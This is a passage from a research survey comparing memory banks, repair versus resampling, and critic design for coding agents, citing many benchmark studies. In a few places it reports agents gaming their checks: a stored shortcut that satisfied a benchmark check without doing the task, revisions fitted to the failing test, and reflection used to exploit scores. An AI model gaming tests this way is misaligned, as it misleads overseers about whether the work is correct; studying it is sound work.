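Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, store each lesson as an item with a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation. A lesson from the `median` task might look like this (the example is invented):

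```
Title:       Check lists of odd and even length
Description: Code that picks a position in a sorted list may
             work for one kind of length and fail for the other.
Content:     Before finishing, run the function on one list of
             each kind and compare the results with the definition.
```

When a new task arrives, the software converts its description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Before the agent starts, the software finds the past tasks with the most similar embeddings and adds their items to the agent's instructions.

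Afterward, a language model reads the record of the run and labels it a success or a failure, without access to the correct answer. Another prompt is used to draw general lessons from the run, which are strategies that worked if it succeeded or mistakes to avoid if it failed. The software adds these lessons to the bank without merging them or deleting old ones.

On SWE-bench Verified, the bank raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 34.2% to 38.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0% to 57.4%. Both models also needed fewer steps. Synapse, a rival method that stores records of past runs instead of lessons, reached 35.4% with Flash and 53.4% with Pro. Ouyang and colleagues don't report the spread between repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the 4.6-point and 3.4-point gains is due to chance.

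The judge that labels the runs is a critic, and its mistakes can stay in the bank after the task ends. If it accepts a failed repair, the bank stores a bad strategy as one that works. On a set of web shopping tasks, the judge was right 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges that were right 70% to 90% of the time and found little difference in the agent's success rate, though perfect labels worked best.

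A bank of notes that only grows will eventually become too long, but having a model rewrite it can erase most of its content. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports such a loss in an earlier system, whose model rewrote all its notes after every task. At one step the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no notes.

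Their own system, ACE, keeps a "playbook" of separate entries. A generator attempts the task and marks which entries helped or misled it, a reflector draws lessons from the attempt, and a curator turns them into a few new entries. Ordinary software, rather than a model, merges these into the playbook, updates a count of how often each entry was helpful or harmful, and removes near-duplicates. This design prevents any single step from erasing the whole playbook. In practice, the pruning seems weaker than the design suggests. According to *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026), the released code only adds entries, and the playbook can quickly grow too long.

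Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated email, file and other apps. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the average score rose from 42.4% to 59.5%. The reflector received no correct answers, only signals such as whether the code ran. On a task of labeling financial documents, which provides no comparable signal of mistakes, the same setup lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%.

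### Repeated runs and shuffled tasks

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested whether such gains hold up when experiments are repeated. They ran ReasoningBank and an older method, Agent Workflow Memory, which stores step-by-step routines from successful runs. The tasks involved using websites, not writing code, but the problems they found concern any agent that builds its memory while working. They used GPT-5-mini and ran each experiment three times. They also told the memory system whether the agent had really succeeded, so a mistaken model judge can't explain the results.

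On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 such tasks, the agent succeeded 54.8% of the time without memory. With ReasoningBank, it succeeded 56.3% of the time, a gain of 1.5 points that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). After three more runs, the gain was about the same size and still not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

Ye and colleagues then shuffled the tasks. In two random orders, ReasoningBank scored 49.8% and 50.7%, on average 4.5 points below the agent with no memory. The standard order runs roughly from easy to hard, unlike real users' requests. The agent without memory passed about 75% of the early tasks and fewer than 40% of those after number 150. A bank that starts on easy tasks probably fills with sound lessons before the agent reaches the hard ones.

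On VisualWebArena, where tasks also involve images, ReasoningBank still scored slightly higher than the agent without memory in both shuffled orders. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the WebArena tasks, however, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro also fell below their scores without memory, by 3.6 and 1.0 points.

Memory can also make results less repeatable. Let Xᵢ be 1 if the agent passes task i and 0 if it fails. The score on N tasks is the average of the Xᵢ, and its variance between runs is

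Var(score) = (1/N²) × [Σ Var(Xᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)]

where the second sum covers every pair of tasks. Without memory, success on one task has no effect on any other, so the covariances are zero. With memory, a lucky or unlucky lesson early in the run can affect many later tasks, which then tend to pass or fail together. A set of 180 tasks has 16,110 pairs, so even tiny covariances can add up.

On the 180 WebArena tasks that use GitLab, a site for hosting code, the gap between the best and worst of three runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Across both memory methods and all the groups of tasks, the gap was wider with memory in 17 of 24 cases. With Gemini 2.5 Pro it was wider in only 5 of 12, so memory doesn't always make results vary more between runs. But with gaps this large, a single run can't establish a gain of a few points, with or without memory.

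When Ye and colleagues read the stored lessons, they found many that made sense but didn't apply. Some recommended using an API, a way for programs to communicate directly, although the agent could only use a browser. In another case, a map website failed to load and the agent estimated a driving time from the straight-line distance. The estimate happened to satisfy the benchmark's check, so the agent stored the shortcut and used it again on later map tasks. This is overfitting to the critic by accident, and memory spread it. (Reflection can also lead a model to exploit its score more directly, as experiments with model judges show.)

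To reduce the loss, Ye and colleagues gave the memory system more information when it wrote lessons. It received the scoring rules for the finished task, a record of which actions had failed, and instructions on which kinds of advice to avoid. This raised ReasoningBank's score by 2.9 points in one shuffled order and 1.1 in the other, which they calculate recovered 31% of the loss. Both scores were still below that of the agent without memory, and the researchers don't know what caused the rest of the loss.

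### Memory banks in code repositories

Results for coding agents are mixed, even though tests give them clearer feedback and tasks in one project often touch the same files. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), lessons shared across six coding benchmarks raised the average chance of success within three tries. Abstract insights helped more than detailed records of past runs. Two later benchmarks tested memory from earlier work in the same repository, with less encouraging results.

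*VibeMemBench* (2026) favors memory by testing it on 111 tasks where a lesson from earlier work had already helped one model. It gave the same lesson to five other models. The success rate didn't change for one of them and rose by 1.1 to 4.5 points for the other four, but none of these gains was statistically distinguishable from zero. Irrelevant text brought no gain in any of the three models that received it, so any real benefit came from the lesson's content. With the lesson, all five models also finished in fewer steps.

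The developers then tested how well four existing memory systems, not including ReasoningBank, could build and retrieve lessons from the project's history themselves. They ran each system with three models, and eleven of the twelve combinations did no better than the same model with memory switched off. Useful lessons existed for every task, at least for the model used to select them, but the systems mostly failed to deliver them in a useful form.

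*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts the runs that memory rescues separately from those it spoils. Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempted 133 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it usually failed. It solved 35.3% in fresh runs without memory and 40.4% with the A-Mem memory system and a history of related tasks. The net gain of 5.1 points is 11.4 points from rescued runs minus 6.3 points from runs that would have succeeded without memory. Mixing unrelated tasks into the history lowered rescues to 10.4 points and raised losses to 7.6, which reduced the net gain to 2.8.

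Most of the harm came from agents reusing stored lessons without checking whether they still applied. Shorter notes also left out useful detail. When Chen and colleagues gave the agent the complete records of related past runs instead, it needed about 142 steps per task, versus 178 with A-Mem and 185 without memory. But reading those records took 16.3 million input tokens, compared with 6.1 million for A-Mem.

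## Matched-budget experiments: revise or sample again?

After a program fails, an agent can use its next model call to revise it or to write a new one from the original prompt. In matched-budget experiments, which give both options the same number of programs or tokens, small models usually do better by sampling again. Stronger models sometimes gain from revising, but which option does better depends on the task, the form of the feedback and how the budget is counted.

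### The repair tree

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared revising code with sampling again on a matched budget, using Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the paper's design or dispute its result.

The programs for each task form a repair tree, with the task description at its root. The model writes n drafts independently. For each draft that fails the tests, it writes m pairs of a critique and a repaired program, and the tree stops there, without repairs of repairs. A full tree therefore holds

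n + n × m

programs, and its pass rate competes with pass@k for k = n + nm independent samples. Ten drafts with one repair each make 20 programs, so the rival is pass@20. Both sides used the same temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token.

APPS is a collection of programming puzzles at introductory, interview and competition level. On 300 of its problems, GPT-4's pass rate with ten drafts and one repair of each was 1.05 times its rate with resampling. With two drafts and ten repairs of each (22 programs), it was 0.97 times the resampling rate. The best mix of drafts and repairs beat resampling by 8%. GPT-3.5 gained only marginally on APPS, and only when it started from many drafts.

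The gains are small because repairing beats resampling only if a repair is more likely to pass than a fresh program, and whatever helps repairs pass tends to help fresh programs too. GPT-4's repairs passed 28.8% of the time on introductory problems and 8.6% on competition problems, and its fresh programs also passed more often on the introductory ones. Olausson and colleagues think the number of drafts matters so much because a larger set is more likely to contain one that is nearly right.

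Recounting the budget in tokens, including those in the critiques, did not change the main trends. Repair looked somewhat worse in a variant that worked on one draft at a time, as a person might in a chat window, especially for tasks that the model often solved on the first try.

### Better critiques from stronger models and people

Olausson and colleagues suspected that the models could fix their programs but couldn't tell what was wrong with them. To test this, they kept the model that wrote the code and changed who wrote the critique. On HumanEval, 9.1% of Code Llama's repairs passed when it wrote its own critiques, 20.1% when GPT-3.5 wrote them and 39.3% when GPT-4 did. With critiques from a stronger model, both Code Llama and GPT-3.5 now beat resampling on APPS. But critiques from a larger model cost more per token, which neither way of counting reflects.

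Sixteen participants, nearly all graduate students, explained what was wrong with 40 incorrect programs written by GPT-4. Each program received two human critiques and two from GPT-4, and GPT-4 wrote 25 repairs from each critique. 33.3% of the repairs passed with GPT-4's own critiques, compared with 52.6% with the human ones. On competition problems, human critiques raised the pass rate from 3.7% to 14.7%.

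The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 critiques plainly wrong, compared with 7 of the 80 written by people. In one task, the program had to name the election candidate who had more votes than any other. GPT-4's program required more than half of all votes, so it announced a runoff when the leader had 4 votes out of 11. Its critique proposed also accepting exactly half, which the leader still didn't have. People expressed doubt in 7 of their critiques, and GPT-4 never did.

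The participants saw two of GPT-4's critiques next to the error message and could use outside tools, while GPT-4 worked from the code and the error alone. The 19-point gap is good evidence that better explanations lead to better repairs, but because of these advantages it doesn't measure how much better people are at debugging than GPT-4.

### Seven newer models

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, tested whether the picture had changed with models from 2024 and 2025. Each model had one attempt and up to four repairs, with the error message as feedback. The table gives the percentage of problems solved so far:

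| Model | HumanEval, first attempt | After 1 repair | After 2 | After 4 | MBPP, first attempt | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 76.8 | 55.6 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 89.6 | 90.9 | 93.3 | 67.7 | 90.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 84.8 | 87.2 | 89.6 | 65.4 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2 | 91.5 | 92.7 | 93.9 | 72.0 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 70.8 | 88.3 |
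| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 63.8 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 82.9 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 92.2 |

Every model improved, and the first two repairs brought at least three quarters of the gain. On HumanEval, models repaired about 77% of name errors (references to something the program never defined) and 66% of syntax errors, but only 45% of failed assertions.

Some of these repairs had little to do with programming skill. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored low on HumanEval at first partly because its reasoning text interfered with the software that extracts the code from its answer. In a small trial of 50 competition problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none at first and 8 after repairs. Arimbur attributes the zero partly to the required input and output format.

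Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, show how large this effect can be. They ran five repair tools with three inexpensive models for up to ten repairs and found that most of the gain came in the first three or four. With one of the tools, OpenCodeInterpreter, the first repair raised the number of completed MBPP tasks by 4.6% when the first prompt included the tests, and almost tenfold when it did not. In the second case, the feedback supplied information that the first prompt could have included. The study did not test resampling, but it implies that a fair comparison between revising and resampling should match information as well as budget.

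Arimbur did compare repair with resampling, using five attempts for each on HumanEval:

| Model | Solved by repair (%) | Solved by resampling (%) | Tokens, repair | Tokens, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8 | 79.9 | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3 | 90.9 | 112,000 | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6 | 86.0 | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7 | 92.7 | 102,000 | 223,000 |

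Arimbur concludes that repair becomes worthwhile as models get stronger and always uses fewer tokens than resampling. The evidence for the first claim is weak. Repair ran at temperature 0, where the model always picks the likeliest token, while resampling ran at 0.8, so feedback was not the only difference between them. The leads are also small. Llama 3.3 70B solved four more problems by repair, or 2.4 points, but its first-attempt score varied by 3 points between sessions with the same prompt.

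The saving in tokens depends on when each method stops. The repair loop ended as soon as a program passed, while resampling drew five programs for every problem. Going by the number of problems solved in each round, Llama 3.3 70B made 236 calls for repair, at about 475 tokens each, and 820 for resampling, at about 280 each. If resampling had also stopped at the first passing program, it would have needed a similar number of calls to repair and perhaps 70,000 tokens, well below the 112,000 that repair used.

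### A placebo for feedback

Even a matched comparison between repair and resampling can't show which part of the repair prompt causes any difference, because the prompt contains both the old program and a report of what went wrong with it. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separates the effects of the two by using a placebo, as medical trials do.

There are four retry arms. In the resample arm, the model sees only the original prompt. The placebo arm adds the failed program and a notice that it is incorrect. The feedback arm gives the failed program with the failing input, the expected value and the value the program returned. The reflect arm adds an instruction to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting.

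Verma used three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of small open models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. The benchmark was MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests per problem and 378 problems. All four arms started from the same first programs and allowed up to eight retries at temperature 0.8. A task that passed used no further attempts in any arm. These are the percentages solved after eight retries, with the output tokens used:

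| Retry | 1.5B, solved | Tokens | 3B, solved | Tokens | 7B, solved | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 74.9 | 63,000 | 77.8 | 76,000 | 82.0 | 49,000 |
| Placebo | 68.8 | 90,000 | 70.9 | 89,000 | 80.2 | 59,000 |
| Feedback | 68.8 | 129,000 | 73.5 | 84,000 | 81.0 | 55,000 |
| Reflect | 68.8 | 345,000 | 74.3 | 284,000 | 82.8 | 122,000 |

The real test results had no statistically detectable advantage over the placebo, with differences of 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points. The 2.6-point difference amounts to about ten problems, so the experiment may have missed a small benefit. Showing the model its failed program did measurable harm, lowering scores by 6.1 points at 1.5B and 6.9 at 3B. At 7B, the 1.9-point loss and reflection's 0.8-point lead over resampling could both be due to chance.

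The 1.5B model solved 56.6% of the problems with its first programs. The feedback loop appears to add 12.2 points, but resampling added 18.3. In a before-and-after study, which has no resampling comparison, the feedback loop would have looked helpful.

### Anchoring on a failed program

Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, meaning that the model's next program stays close to the failed one it was shown. The paper scores the similarity of consecutive programs from 0 to 1, based on the longest stretches of text they share. When the model saw its previous attempt, 33% to 68% of retries scored above 0.95, making them nearly identical to that attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. Reflection cut the share of near-copies by about a third and was the best or joint best of the three arms that showed the old program.

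The harm seems specific to the model's own failed attempt, rather than a result of long prompts confusing small models. When Verma put two correct solutions to other tasks in front of the prompt, they made no significant difference. The small models also ran with compressed weights, which can weaken a model's use of its context, but the 1.5B model showed the same penalty with uncompressed weights. DeepSeek-Coder, a model family from a different company, also showed the same penalty.

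Across six configurations, the penalty shrank as the first programs got better, with a correlation of 0.96. The last column below divides the penalty by the share of tasks that failed at first:

| Model | First programs that passed (%) | Penalty for showing the failed program (points) | Penalty per initially failed task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20.1 | 13.8 | 17 |
| Qwen 1.5B, uncompressed | 56.1 | 7.9 | 18 |
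| Qwen 1.5B, compressed | 56.6 | 6.1 | 14 |
| Qwen 3B | 59.8 | 6.9 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.8 | 4.5 | 11 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.9 | 1.9 | 7 |

Verma interprets the correlation as the harm from committing to a bad first attempt, which shrinks as first attempts improve. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, because only failed tasks are retried, and a model that fails 80% of tasks can lose far more points than one that fails 29%. The penalty per failed task is roughly level across the first four rows and drops only for the two largest models. That drop still suggests the penalty might vanish a little above 7B, as Verma expects, but the experiment includes no model that large.

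### Parallel and sequential sampling with hidden tests

The repair studies by Olausson and colleagues, Arimbur and Verma all score programs with the tests that supplied the feedback, so they can't detect overfitting to the critic. A revision that special-cases the failing input counts as a success if it passes the rest of the suite. Resampling mostly avoids this risk. This biases the comparison toward repair, which makes Verma's result against repair more convincing and the narrow wins for repair elsewhere less so.

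Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and two smaller open models on 167 LiveCodeBench problems. All three models write out a long train of thought before answering. Each problem has a few public tests, which served as feedback, and many held-out private tests, which determined the score.

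In parallel sampling, the model writes several solutions independently, and the software submits the one that passes the most public tests and extra tests written by Gemini. In sequential sampling, the model writes one solution after another, with either the latest solution or all earlier ones in its context, and submits the last. In some versions, the context also includes errors from the public tests. Parallel sampling did better than sequential sampling with all three models when both produced the same number of solutions.

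Gu and colleagues tested three explanations for why parallel sampling did better. One was that parallel sampling selects the best of several solutions, while a sequential chain may break a correct solution and then submit the broken version. This did happen, but when they also selected the best solution from each chain, the gap narrowed without closing. When they used the private tests to select solutions for both methods, the gap widened, so the parallel samples must have included correct solutions to more problems.

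Another possibility was that earlier solutions make the context too long. The researchers put up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code before the question, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy barely changed (62.2% with no extra code and 63.2% with 32,000 tokens).

The remaining explanation was reduced exploration. When the models could see earlier solutions, they thought for much less time and produced more similar programs. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning, Gemini 2.5 Flash's solutions averaged 0.88 when generated in parallel and 0.96 when generated in sequence. In one chain, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept failing the same public test, and its fifth, seventh and eighth programs were identical. This is the same anchoring that Verma described, measured differently and in much more capable models.

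Another experiment also gave the chain errors from the private tests. It then caught up with parallel sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 14B open model, but not for the 7B one. With public tests alone, a chain could stop at a wrong solution, and the private errors kept it going. But once the model has seen those errors, the private tests are no longer held out, so we can't tell whether the extra passes come from better programs or from programs fitted to the tests.

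### Choosing at each step between repair and a fresh start

An agent can choose between revising and sampling again as it works. *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes REx, an algorithm that decides after every failure which program to repair next. One of its options is an empty program, which means starting afresh.

REx treats the chance θ that repairing a given program will solve the task as an unknown, and describes its current belief about θ with a beta distribution, a standard curve for uncertain probabilities. Let h be the fraction of tests that the program passes, N the number of failed repairs so far, and C a constant that sets how much weight h gets. The belief is

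θ ~ Beta(1 + C·h, 1 + C·(1 − h) + N)

and its average is (1 + C·h) / (2 + C + N). For a fresh start the C terms drop out, which leaves an average of 1 / (2 + N), where N counts the fresh programs that have failed. At each step REx draws a random value from every program's distribution and picks the program with the highest draw. This method, Thompson sampling, usually picks the most promising option but still gives the others a chance.

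With C = 10, a first draft that passes 80% of the tests has an average of 9/12, or 0.75. The average for a fresh start is 1/3, so REx will probably repair the draft. After 15 failed repairs, the draft's average falls to 9/27, also 1/3, and a fresh start is about as attractive. If the first draft had passed no tests, its average would have been 1/12, and REx would most likely have started again.

Tang and colleagues tested REx mainly with GPT-4. It needed about half as many calls as the best competing method on competition problems from APPS, and between a fifth and a half as many on a set of software verification tasks. It did not reduce the number of calls on introductory APPS problems. REx usually solved only slightly more problems in the end. The competing methods were mostly fixed schedules for repairing programs, so these results are better evidence about the value of switching than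 about how repair compares with pure resampling. In *Wider or Deeper?*, Misaki, Inoue and colleagues (2025) made that comparison. Their method, which also chooses at each step between a new solution and a revision, beat repeated sampling on coding and engineering tasks.

The fraction of tests passed is a crude guide to how close a program is to working, since a program that fails one test may need a one-character fix or a new algorithm. In *Make Every Expansion Count*, Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues (2026) train a small separate model to estimate this distance. The repairing model first describes several possible edits. The small model takes each description, along with the test output and a diagnosis of the failure, and estimates how many steps that edit is from a working program. It then picks the most promising edit before any new code is written. In cases where a fix could be reached,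 this method needed 11.5 revisions on average to find one, compared with 14.6 for the best rival and 16.5 for picking edits at random. With eleven repairing models that the small model had not trained on, the lead was small, with 84.8% of problems solved within 16 revisions compared with 83.8% for REx.

Without the test output and diagnosis, the small model needed 16% more revisions. So test results contain useful information, even though Verma's models did not measurably benefit from it when they rewrote their programs. That information may be easier to use for choosing among repairs than for writing one.

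### Frontier models and whole repositories

*CUDABeaver* (Li, Fazzini and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on seven recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Each of its 213 tasks supplies a faulty GPU program and its error. The model gets five calls per task and either builds on its own failed attempts or returns each time to the original faulty program. A repair passes if it gives correct results and runs at 70% or more of the speed of a reference program.

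Building on failed attempts raised Qwen3.6-Plus's score from 13.1% to 23.0% and Qwen3.6-27B's from 13.6% to 19.2%. It lowered the score of GPT-5.4, the strongest model, from 34.7% to 29.1%, and that of Kimi-k2.6 from 21.1% to 18.8%. For the other three models, the difference was less than 1.5 points.

GPT-5.4's deficit depended on how the harness (the software that runs the tests) presented the errors. By default, the harness sorted each error into a category and wrote a tailored message. When GPT-5.4 saw the raw error text instead, it solved 43.7% by revision, well ahead of resampling. With no feedback, it solved 31.0%, slightly more than with the tailored messages. It also did better with one past attempt in its context (33.3%) than with four (29.1%), which is consistent with anchoring. But trying several formats makes a winning one easy to find, and the best format differed from model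 to model.

The comparison has other flaws. Revision ran at temperature 0.7 and resampling at 1.0. The revision loop also stopped after the same error occurred three times in a row. Most of GPT-5.4's failures ended this way, so revision often used fewer than its full five calls. Both methods were also subject to anchoring because they started from a faulty program written by someone else. Revision then built on the model's own failed attempts, while resampling returned to the original program each time.

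GPT-5.4 solved 55.5% of the tasks with no speed requirement, but only 37.5% when its programs had to run at a tenth of the reference speed or faster. About a third of its passing repairs had therefore replaced an optimized program with one more than ten times slower than the reference, which a test suite alone would miss.

In whole software projects, one sample is a complete agent run, so the choice is between longer runs and more runs. *SWE-Lego*, a January 2026 study of open models on SWE-bench Verified, compares the two at equal waiting time. It finds that extra turns help most while runs are short. Once longer runs stop helping, most further gains come from running several in parallel and letting a verifier pick one. *SWE-Master* (2026) raised the limit from 25 to 150 turns and reached 61.4% with a single run per task.

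*SWE-Replay* (2026) reuses earlier runs instead of starting every run from scratch. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved more tasks than plain repeated sampling and cost up to 17.4% less. REx also gains from returning selectively to partial work. None of these three studies tests an agent without feedback, so they can't show how much the errors and test results contribute within a run.

### Why the answers differ

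On short Python tasks, much of the disagreement follows model strength. Resampling is clearly better for models of up to 3B parameters, the two methods are close at 7B and 8B, and from 17B upward repair does as well or slightly better. GPT-5.4 doesn't fit this pattern, though its strength on ordinary code may not carry over to the CUDA tasks, where most of its first attempts failed. The weaker Qwen3.6-Plus failed even more often and gained the most from revising, so first-draft quality doesn't fully explain the results either.

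The findings on difficulty seem to contradict each other. GPT-3.5 gained most from repair on competition problems, where repair beat resampling by 34%, and REx saved calls only on the harder sets. Yet for Gemini 2.5 Flash, parallel sampling had its largest lead over revision on hard problems. The difference probably comes from how the methods search. Olausson and colleagues got their best results by spreading repairs over many drafts, and REx abandons a draft that keeps failing. The chains that lost to parallel sampling followed a single line of revisions for up to eight solutions. The first approach to a hard problem is often wrong, and if a chain never abandons it, all revisions after the first few are wasted.

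Temperature can bias a comparison in either direction. At 0, a model that returns its old program gets the same error and faces the same prompt again, so it may never produce a different program. This happened in an early version of Verma's experiment, where the model returned an identical program at every step. A higher temperature avoids this problem but makes each program slightly less reliable. Olausson and colleagues used 0.8 for both methods, as did Verma, so their comparisons are less confounded by temperature than Arimbur's or the one on CUDA tasks.

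The comparison between revising and resampling also depends on whether the budget counts programs, tokens or waiting time, and on when resampling stops. Drawing five programs at once uses budget on the other four even when the first passes, which is why resampling appeared to need twice as much budget as repair for Llama 3.3 70B.

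## Experiments that change who writes the critique and what it says

In experiments by Olausson and colleagues, repairs succeeded more often when a stronger model or a person explained the fault. Verma found no detectable benefit from real test results over a placebo. A likely reason for both results is that feedback helps only when it contains information the model lacked and can use. The experiments below test this by changing the critic or the content of its feedback. Several use math problems, exam questions or games instead of code.

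### A model as its own critic

The simplest critic is the model itself, working without tests, tools or other outside feedback. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model wrote an answer, commented on it and rewrote it, for up to four rounds. The prompts included example comments that named a specific fault and proposed a specific change. In one case, the model wrote a loop to add up the numbers from 1 to N. It then commented that the loop was slow and suggested the formula N(N + 1)/2, which it used in the next version.

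The share of programs that GPT-4 managed to speed up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%, but its score on math word problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. A wrong step in a tidy calculation is harder to spot than a slow loop, and ChatGPT commented "everything looks good" on 94% of math answers. The gain on math exceeded 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

Madaan and colleagues also varied the comments. ChatGPT sped up 27.5% of programs with specific comments, 26.0% with generic ones such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", and 24.8% with none. These results are in the expected order, but the differences are small.

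Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that earlier successes had depended on outside help. On grade-school math problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when the software used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Without those answers, accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the correct answers and fell to 41.8% without them. Software with access to the answers stopped the revisions once the model was right, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one.

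Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in a Self-Refine task that asks the model to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words. The feedback prompt explained the task better than the first prompt did. When they put the better instructions in the first prompt, the score without revision was 81.8%, and self-correction lowered it to 75.1%.

### Reasoning models without outside help

Those models are obsolete, and newer ones often check their own work before they answer, but this hasn't settled the dispute. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passed only if GPT-4.1 judged that it met all of them.

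Revising without help made little difference. By the fifth version, Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone from 29.5% to 31.3%, GPT-5 from 27.5% to 29.1% and DeepSeek-R1 from 8.1% to 7.9%. When the software listed the requirements the previous answer had missed, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 94.7%, GPT-5 79.0% and Claude Opus 4.1 98.4%.

Lee and colleagues then showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the complete checklist, with no advice on how to meet it, and it reached 75.8%. When they revealed only half the requirements, models dealt with those but made little progress on the rest. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can fix faults but struggle to find them. The experiment may exaggerate this weakness, because a model without the checklist also has to guess what the grader wants. Most of the checklists come from reference answers, so an item can give away part of the solution.

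Other results are more favorable to self-correction. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model resolved 70% of the problems in naturally occurring examples without seeing any feedback and 89% with it. A small model resolved 26% without feedback and 53% with it. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found the largest gains on logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro from 97.0% to 100%. On expert-level exam questions, which are hard to check, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers and spoiled 9.3%. Stav and colleagues did not test code or compare self-correction with sampling again.

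Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula that helps to explain why the results differ. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, r the chance that revision fixes a wrong answer, and h the chance that it spoils a right one. Revising every answer changes accuracy by

(1 − a)·r − a·h

This is positive only if a is below r / (r + h). On yes/no reading questions, Llama 3.1 70B fixed 35% of its wrong answers and made only 5.4% of its right ones wrong, so revision would raise accuracy only if the initial accuracy were below about 87%. The model started at 89% and lost 1.1 points. With the same rates and a starting accuracy of 50%, it would have gained almost 15 points. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of open models and tasks.

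When more of the first answers are correct, the result depends more on leaving those answers unchanged. A reliable test suite keeps a coding agent from revising a correct program by ending the loop when the program passes.

### Tests that the model writes itself

Often no such suite exists, and the agent writes its own tests, as Reflexion did. Running them gives the model real information about what its program does, but the expected values are still the model's guesses. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, measured how often those guesses mislead it. (This is a different group from the one behind Self-Debugging.)

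Each of four models wrote ten tests per problem. On HumanEval, 89.8% of GPT-4o's tests had the right expected output, but all ten were right for only 59.1% of problems. As a result, 33.5% of its first programs were correct but failed at least one test. Another 9.8% were wrong and failed, so more than three quarters of the programs that failed were correct.

To see how a false alarm does damage, take the correct version of `median`. Suppose the model writes this test:

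```python
assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2
```

It forgot to sort the list and averaged the 1 and the 3. The right answer is 2.5, which is what the function returns, so the feedback reads "expected 2, got 2.5". The model trusts the test and removes the sorting:

```python
def median(xs):
    n = len(xs)
    if n % 2 == 0:
        return (xs[n // 2 - 1] + xs[n // 2]) / 2
    return xs[n // 2]
```

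This version passes the new test. It also passes the original test, because `[1, 2, 3, 4]` is already sorted. The proxy score has changed from fail to pass, but `median([5, 1, 4])` now returns 1 instead of 4.

GPT-4o made a similar mistake on HumanEval. The task was to return the largest index at which a number is smaller than the one before it. For `[5, 4, 3, 2, 1]`, the program correctly returned 4, but the model's own test expected 1, so GPT-4o rewrote the program to return the first such index instead of the last.

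Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback. The first gave only a pass-or-fail verdict. The second added the failed test's input, the expected value and the program's output. The third was a trace of variable values, recorded block by block as in LDB, with no verdict or expected value, so the model had to judge for itself whether each step fit the task description. In the `median` example, the model would see the list become `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and the function average 2 and 3, which matches the definition of a median.

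The table shows the change in the percentage of problems solved after two rounds, measured with the benchmarks' own tests:

| Model | Feedback | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Verdict | −1.2 | +1.0 | +3.1 |
| | Test details | −2.4 | 0.0 | +2.0 |
| | Trace | +0.6 | +2.6 | +1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Verdict | −2.4 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| | Test details | −9.7 | −1.6 | −6.5 |
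| | Trace | −1.8 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | Verdict | −4.3 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
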